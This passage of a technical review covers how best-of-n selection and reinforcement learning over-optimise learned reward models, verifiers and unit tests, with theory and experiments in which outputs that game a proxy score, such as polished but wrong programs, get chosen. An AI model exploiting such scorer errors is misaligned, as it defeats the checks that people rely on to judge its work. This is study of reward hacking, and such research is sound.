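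The assumption that errors are independent of quality matters as much as the shape of the tail. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, but with a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. A right answer still outscores a wrong one 67% of the time. The share of answers that are right is 67% at a score of 2, but only 14% at a score of 4 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Wrong answers dominate the top of the ranking because their scores vary more. As n grows, V(n) approaches zero, which is worse than random choice and worse than the outcome with heavy-tailed independent errors.

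Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Gaussian errors whose variance depends on quality. If a single quality level has the largest variance, V(n) approaches that level as n grows. So if the errors vary most for bad outputs, a long enough search returns bad outputs.

### Simulated tests

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a fall only when the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

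In the main tests, 54 of the 162, quality was spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit. V(n) fell clearly in 24 of them, was still at its highest at n = 512 in 20, and reached a plateau or gave an unclear result in 10. All 24 falls came from the four error distributions with the heaviest tails, Student's t with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, which produced a fall at every level of correlation. Gaussian and Laplace errors never produced one.

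Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom also produced no fall, although it too is heavy-tailed and the theory predicts an eventual return to the average. The return is so slow that it had barely begun at n = 512, so a team that saw only these curves could not have distinguished them from the Gaussian ones.

A higher correlation delayed and reduced the fall in quality but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. A scorer with a correlation of 0.95 would look excellent on most benchmarks, but quality under best-of-n would still fall beyond 32 candidates.

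With right-or-wrong answers, 28 of 54 settings showed a clear fall, compared with only 17 when quality was Gaussian. The theorem does not cover the Gaussian case, because Gaussian quality has no upper limit, so an extreme score may reflect extreme quality.

In 12 further settings, Gui and colleagues made the variance of Gaussian errors depend on quality. When good outputs had the noisiest scores, V(n) was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. When bad outputs had the noisiest scores, V(n) fell clearly in four of six. The largest drop was 1.94, which exceeded the gap of 1.73 between average and best possible quality, so selection must have ended up worse than random choice. In one of the settings where V(n) fell, it did so after n = 32 even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was 83%.

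These simulations support the mathematics, including in some settings that only loosely fit its assumptions. But Gui and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so the simulations don't show which kind of error real scorers make.

### Heavy tails under a KL limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the same division between light and heavy tails for models trained against a reward model. Developers often penalise such a model for its KL divergence from the original, hoping that a model that stays close will not exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa et al. prove that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not. Some models then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence close to zero, but their outputs are no better on average than the original's.

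The construction takes the outputs with a proxy score above a very high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average proxy score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With heavy tails, the original probability shrinks so slowly as t rises that this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero.

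For example, suppose that scores above t have probability 1/t³, and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The new model produces an output scoring above t once in 100,000 draws. This adds 10 to its average proxy score with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2. Users would hardly notice a difference, because the other 99,999 outputs come from almost the same distribution as before.

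The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them. Best-of-n would need a very large number of candidates to reach them, because drawing n candidates multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. In the example, the extreme outputs originally had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so raising it to one in 100,000 would take about ten trillion candidates.

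Two of their other theorems are closer to best-of-n. The theorems apply to a system that picks at random among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to that of the original model if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. These results agree with Gui and colleagues' classification, which uses a different model of selection.

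Kwa and colleagues also tested real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the mid-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a trained model could exploit without a large KL divergence from the original model. Producing the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy score by only about 0.02.

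This is weak evidence that best-of-n is safe. A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about outputs rarer than one in several thousand. The tests also measured the spread of proxy scores, whereas over-optimisation depends on how quality varies with the score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of quality. They think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation, although they also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

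The problem can occur even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In one example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact for outputs with quality below −1 or above 1, but makes Gaussian errors with variance 4 for the mediocre outputs in between. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, so average quality stays bounded as the proxy score rises. It would grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

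The limit for average quality is 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, the overall average, but their point still holds. Average quality is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1 but only 0.34 among those that score above 3, before it climbs slowly towards 1. Quality therefore rises, falls and rises again, as before, with a fairly ordinary pattern of errors.

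### When the search covers every attainable outcome

Best-of-n searches only a sample of a model's outputs. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more powerful search, in which an agent can bring about any outcome its circumstances allow and picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward. They ask how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

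In the simplest model, each outcome has a small probability of being safe and another probability, p, of being attainable. The designer must fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in every set that might be the attainable one. There are about 1/p such sets. The information required is at least 1/p times the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with the desired chance of safety and the other with the chance that a random attainable outcome is safe.

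Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The divergence is 2.33 bits, so the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. The model predicts catastrophe only if, compared with this example, safe outcomes are far rarer or each outcome is far less likely to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues believe this is the case. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

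The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. They learn from thousands of comparisons and then score answers that nobody has compared. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that grouping would not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same circumstances. How well real preferences generalise across outcomes is an empirical question that the model does not settle.

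A proxy unrelated to quality has very different effects in best-of-n and in Marklund and colleagues' model. In best-of-n, its calibration curve is flat, and the result equals the average at every n. In Marklund and colleagues' model, it is disastrous. An agent acting at random achieves little and does little harm, but a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal can reach harmful outcomes that random behaviour almost never would. Best-of-n gets closer to this danger as n grows, but only for outputs that the language model already writes occasionally.

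Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns milder optimisation. Even if proxies can carry only a little information about true preferences, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best uninformed behaviour, provided that the uninformed options differ in quality. In a closely related model with Gaussian rewards, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* bounds the possible gain. The bound grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Goldilocks' Law shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a reward model trained in the usual way may not be one.

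## Reranking with learned reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of how many candidates best-of-n can draw with a learned reward model before the chosen answers get worse. They found that quality rises and then falls as n grows. Later tests with public reward models found this decline much less often, partly because the reward models were better and partly because most of these tests drew far fewer candidates.

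### A reward model in place of people

Neighbouring values of n differ so slightly that tracing a best-of-n curve would take a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human comparisons. The experiment had four steps:

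1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred.
3. The team trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. Best-of-n picked answers by the proxy score, and the gold model scored the winners.

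Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score over a single answer closely follows

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The gain starts out proportional to d, peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), and is back to zero at d = a/b. (One of their captions gives a/(2b) as the height of the peak, but that is its location.)

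They chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to results they had already seen.

The formula implies a gentle fall. Suppose the peak is at n = 64:

| n | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 0% | 69% | 85% | 100% | 87% | 40% |

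Stopping at 8 candidates loses 15% of the possible gain, and overshooting to 1,000 loses 13%. The formula must eventually fail, because its value falls without limit as d grows, whereas true quality must settle at that of the highest-scoring answers the generator can write.

These are averages over many instructions, and results for single questions can differ quite a lot from them. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers ranked by a proxy of 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water into its cavity, and it scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer.

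### What size and data changed in 2022

Larger proxies over-optimised less. The constant b shrank smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the number of parameters grew. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on unusual answers, so they interpret the smaller b as greater robustness. Generator size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

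Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data made little difference. On a measure of prediction error where guessing gives 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

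There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons allow the same amount of search before over-optimisation, whether their accuracy comes from more parameters or more data. If so, a team could use held-out error to compare scorers with little compute before running best-of-n.

The design's main weakness is that it uses a model in place of people, so the experiment misses any gap between the gold model and what people want, as with the pothole. This could make it understate or overstate over-optimisation. All the reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, so they are more likely to share errors, which would hide losses. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. On the other hand, the experiment penalises a proxy for failing to copy quirks of the gold model that no human rater has.

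### How much search the training data can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing formula for how gain depends on data, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed in selection. The gain therefore rises only when the smaller of the two does, which takes more search if it is K and more data if it is log M.

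They derive this from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The system sees M comparisons and then picks a relevant answer, while keeping its average KL divergence from the generator to at most K. Its average gain then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

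The limit from K, the KL divergence, comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f after selection is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ before selection. Here we use f = t(reward − mean reward), for some positive t. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). Even a perfect scorer cannot exceed this limit, but it comes close. At n = 1,000 the limit is 3.44σ, and the best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24σ.

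The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the system finds the best of the relevant answers it has data on, and the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

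Aouad and colleagues construct a system that gets close to these limits. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. About p√(2M) of the ranked answers are relevant to a given prompt. The system draws a random group of up to eᴷ of these and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. When M and K are large, its gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. If the comparisons are noisy, the system ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from noise vanishes as M grows.

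They advise letting K grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M, and a team that doubles its comparisons can double its candidates. The advice covers how fast n should grow but not what n should be, because nobody knows p for a real system.

They warn that increasing K faster risks over-optimisation, but their theorem doesn't show this. The scorer in their construction scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons. Answers with higher scores therefore have higher rewards on average, so extra search in their model is wasted but never harmful. The theorem explains why the gain levels off, but the fall after the peak must come from how real reward models differ from this ideal scorer.

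### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold reward model was Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Pairing these answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy's selections reached at any n.

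For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Returns to data clearly diminish very fast, but the exact form is less certain. A line in log M fits this proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two forms are hard to tell apart because √log M rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000, and over that range it is nearly a straight line in log M. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √log M has a small but statistically significant advantage.

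The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the gold model's estimated preferences, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a softer rule that gives every candidate some chance of selection. It does not seem to depend on normally distributed rewards, since the gold scores for the four prompts they examined were all skewed towards low values.

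Aouad and colleagues' advice warrants caution because it requires the best n to grow in proportion to M, which they did not test. They plotted complete best-of-n curves for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but fitted only the height of the peak, not its location. They also used gold scores to find the peak, which a team with only a proxy can't do.

Second, they increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

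The third is a gap between the theory and the test. The theory, like Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, treats the values of different answers as unrelated, so using a proxy to select among entirely new answers would bring no gain. In the experiments it did bring a gain, although none of the test prompts appeared in training. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but the model doesn't explain how it carries over. The square-root law is therefore better supported as a description of these experiments than as a consequence of the proof.

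A smaller test with another gold model shows why teams shouldn't compare reward models by the proxy scores they give the outputs they select. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests best-of-n with three reward models trained on the same 40,000 examples, with n up to 405. The standard reward model gave its selected outputs the highest normalised proxy scores, but those outputs had the lowest gold scores. The paper treats this as strong evidence of over-optimisation. That slightly overstates the result, because the gold scores of one model's selections can be lower than the others' at every n and still rise as n grows.

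### How often public reward models fail

Gui and colleagues measured quality by correctness instead of using a gold model. They took public collections of answers to five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), MBPP+ (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the answers. Each benchmark had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. Thirteen public reward models scored every answer, giving 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model.

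For each pair, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer. This happened in only six pairs, and all six were on MBPP+:

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
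| Nemotron-4-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2, 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Selecting with Starling-RM-7B, the larger InternLM2 or Nemotron-4-340B was clearly worse from the start than choosing a program at random. The other two losses were less certain. Nemotron-4-340B was the largest of the thirteen reward models, so size did not prevent harm.

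Ranking accuracy would have exposed all six. A coin flip puts a right program above a wrong one 50% of the time, and four of the six reward models did worse than that. In theory, a scorer can rank ordinary answers well and still fail at the very top, but none of these failures was of that kind. (For reinforcement learning, accuracy has a different shortcoming. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach very slowly if its scores are too close together. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking.)

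How well a reward model did on a benchmark also depended on which language model had written the answers. When Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, the four that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and best-of-32 did 17.8 points worse than the best smaller n. The other five failing reward models also helped with some generators and hurt with others. A team that changes its generator therefore needs to test its scorer again, even if the task stays the same.

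The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks of their own behaviour. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only correlations. A possible explanation is that a reward model scores a program without running it, so a neat program with a bug may score higher than an untidy one that works.

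### A fall that came from the scorer's input

In a second set of tests, Gui and colleagues drew many more candidates, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Four public reward models scored each answer together with its question, as is normal. None of the eight resulting curves had a statistically clear fall up to n = 256.

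The researchers then gave the reward models only the answers, without the questions. On MATH-500, this clearly hurt one of them, Tulu-3 8B. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and correctness then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The 1% of answers it scored highest had been correct 5.4 points more often than average with the question included, but were correct 3.1 points less often than average without it. The answers it now ranked highest were shorter and less likely to contain a final answer in the required format.

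The change of layout probably caused at least part of the failure in the answer-only test. Reward models expect a conversation in which a user asks and an assistant replies, but in that test the answer took the place of the user's message. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal layout and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the best n was 96 and there was no clear fall, so the missing question alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. This kind of formatting mistake is easy to make and doesn't produce an error message.

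These tests also show that ranking accuracy does not always reveal a failure, because similar accuracies went with quite different results at the top of the ranking. Without the questions, Tulu-3 had an accuracy of 58% on MATH-500, where it failed, and 57% on GSM8K, where there was no clear fall. When the researchers paired each MATH-500 answer with the wrong question, accuracy was 61%, but the top 1% of answers were still correct 2.3 percentage points more often than average.

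### Falls with weak proxies

Falls in the gold score are easier to find when proxies are trained on little data. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) trained 1-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. Their gold model had 2.8 billion parameters and learned from all 9,600 comparisons. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, and with limited training data it fell beyond n = 32.

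The proxies agreed only loosely with the gold model. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 with 1,000 comparisons, 0.33 with 2,000 and 0.36 with 4,000. Jinnai and colleagues also cite Dubois et al. (2023), who found in AlpacaFarm that best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree with one another about a quarter of the time, so this much label noise is realistic.

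Loose agreement between reward models seems to be normal for open-ended instructions, so unusually bad scorers probably do not explain these falls. Jinnai and colleagues measured how well three public reward models agreed with Eurus-RM-7B, the gold model in their main experiments. The rank correlations were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, hardly better than those of the proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons.

### Why the results differ

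Much of the difference comes from the strength of the proxy. If scores are roughly normal, rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.36 correspond to ranking accuracies of about 56% to 62%. The six reward models that failed on MBPP+ were 39% to 54% accurate, and Tulu-3 was 58% accurate when it failed. The reward models in the mathematics tests were 71% to 81% accurate with the question included, and showed no clear fall. The comparison is rough, because ordering right and wrong answers is a different task from predicting a gold score, but in both studies the clear falls came from scorers with an accuracy of about 62% or less.

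The public collections have only 32 answers per prompt, so they could not have revealed the falls that Jinnai and colleagues saw beyond n = 32. Even 256 answers may be too few. If a curve follows Gao and colleagues' formula and peaks at n = 64, it loses only 4% of its peak gain by n = 256, or 0.4 points for a scorer that adds 10 points of correctness at its peak. The MATH-500 test of Tulu-3 with normal input could not have detected a fall that small, because its confidence interval for the fall ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points. The mathematics results therefore rule out a large fall by n = 256 but not a slow one.

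It is harder to say how much depends on the task. All six failures on the public collections involved code, but they came from one benchmark of short Python problems and the same set of programs. The results are strong evidence that some general-purpose reward models are bad at judging such programs, but weak evidence about code in general. We can infer little from them about open-ended writing, which has no correctness check and is where Jinnai and colleagues found their falls.

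The type of evaluation score also affects what a study can detect. Selection changes correctness only on prompts that have both right and wrong candidates, so prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong make any fall in average accuracy smaller. A gold model gives every answer a graded score and can detect much smaller changes, but some of those changes may reflect its own biases. Eurus-RM-7B, the gold model in Jinnai and colleagues' main experiments, is also the reward model whose choices on MBPP+ got worse after n = 2, though it may still score responses to everyday instructions reasonably well.

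None of these experiments measured human ratings as n grew. Jinnai and colleagues say a human evaluation would be desirable, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Nakano and colleagues used human judges for WebGPT, but only up to n = 64.

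## Reranking with verifiers, unit tests and simulators

Reward models score a program without running it, which may be why several of them did badly on short Python problems. A unit test runs the program on a sample input and compares the output with the correct one. But a wrong program can pass every test if none of them triggers its bug. False positives like this limit how much a system can gain from drawing more candidates, even when a check classifies nearly all of them correctly.

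### A check that is right 94% of the time

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model's answers are correct 80% of the time on the easy problems and 1% of the time on the hard ones. The check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, so it classifies about 94% of the model's answers correctly. The system draws n answers for each problem and returns one that passes, picking at random if several do. If none passes, it abstains.

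For a single problem, let a be the chance that an answer is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. At least one of n answers passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and a passing answer is correct with probability a/s. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ),

a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends to mixtures of models. Drawing more answers pushes the second factor towards 1 but leaves a/s unchanged, so a/s is a ceiling. On easy problems it is 0.8/0.82, or 98%. On hard problems it is 0.01/0.109, or 9%, because wrong answers are so common there that even a tenth of them far outnumber the correct ones.

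| n | Share answered correctly | Share answered wrongly | Net score if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Whether extra search helps depends on the evaluation score. The share of problems answered correctly keeps rising, from 0.41 to 0.53, but the net score peaks at n = 2 and is close to zero by n = 50, so the system over-optimises by that measure. After two draws the system has answered 97% of the easy problems, and later draws go almost entirely to hard ones, where 91% of passing answers are wrong. On a hard problem, returning a passing answer scores −0.82 on average, while abstaining scores 0.

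The best n depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. Each draw on a hard problem has a 1% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 9.9% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, so unlimited search is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the reward for a right one. If the penalty is four times the reward, the system should draw once, and if it is more than about seven times the reward, the system should never answer.

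### Code that passes weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the model behind this example in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) and measured the effect on real code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They checked solutions with the original tests and scored them with the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote. Weak tests caused most of the gap. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems studied, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

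Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each wrong program returned. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At higher penalties it was sometimes zero. At low penalties, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Nobody knows what ratio of penalty to reward is typical in practice, so the finding that fewer than ten attempts is best applies only to particular ratios.

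Iyengar retested 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises steeply with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues' main result concerns a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls with ability. The two results can both be true because strong models write few wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then 17% of its passing programs are wrong, assuming all correct programs pass. Under the same assumption, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

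Test suites, like reward models, therefore need rechecking when the generator changes. A team can also adjust the pass mark if the verifier gives a graded score, but not if it is a pass/fail test suite. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed mark more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared once Iyengar set the mark separately for each generator.

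*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% on a random sample of 300 problems. In the worked example, the same cut would raise the ceiling on hard problems from 11% to 32%. An extra test can never let more wrong programs through, but a faulty one can reject correct programs.

Some existing test suites are quite strict. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 model-written fixes that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of LeetCode, a programming-contest site, rejected only four.

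### When a model writes the tests

Stroebl and colleagues relied on tests written by people, but deployed systems rarely have such tests for a new task. Models can write the tests instead, but they may make the same mistake about the task in both the program and the tests.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured this with four recent models. Each wrote test suites from a specification, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request:

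| Model | Suites that pass the correct implementation | Suites that fail wrong implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |

Fable 5's test suites failed the correct program 44% of the time and wrong programs only 13% of the time, so choosing by these tests would favour the wrong programs. However, the failure rates for wrong programs rest on few cases, because the researchers could compute them only for repositories where the model itself had written a wrong implementation. There were 7 such repositories for Fable 5 and 20 for GLM-5.2. A model that rarely errs may leave only its subtlest mistakes to test, so these rates are a poor way to rank the four models.

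In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shared misreading by adding a false statement to a programming task, such as that a list is already sorted. They left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs, and tests written from the same misleading description were used to choose one. Across eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the false statement lowered the accuracy of the chosen program by 4 to 14 percentage points. The tests were less likely to include an input that contradicted the false statement. When the researchers removed the statement from only the test-writing prompt, the system chose a wrong program over a correct one less often.

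In the main setting, 77.0% of the chosen programs were correct, although the pool contained a correct program for 89.9% of tasks. Drawing more programs lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and adding more tests from the same source raised it by 1.0 point. A separate check of each program's robustness, with no access to the false statement, raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points. The first two changes had little effect because more programs cannot change the ceiling a/s, and more tests change it only if they catch errors that the existing tests miss.

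### Learned verifiers

With a pass/fail check and a fixed generator, the share of correct answers can level off as the number of samples, n, grows, but it cannot fall. A learned verifier gives graded scores, so accuracy can fall as n grows if wrong answers often get the very highest scores.

A year before Gao and colleagues' study, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reported such a fall in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then began to decline. They attributed the decline to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". In most experiments they used 100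 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

As a remedy, Cobbe and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote on the final answer among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five out of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. Voting reduces the influence of any single overrated solution, but overrated solutions that share a wrong answer can still win. The evidence for the decline is one curve for one verifier on one benchmark. Gui and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark showed no clear fall, but they stopped at 256 answers, before the point where Cobbe and colleagues' curve turned down.

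Verifiers can also do harm earlier, by discarding unfinished solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search in which a verifier chose which partial solutions to continue. On GSM8K, search guided by a verifier that judges each step beat plain sampling by over 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. When each produced 32, it was about 5 points behind. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right, which favours plain sampling because it didn't need a verifier to choose among its solutions.

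That comparison shows only that guided search improved more slowly. A result closer to over-optimisation appeared when the search kept eight partial solutions at each step. Generating more candidates to choose them from did not help, and sometimes lowered the share of problems solved. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

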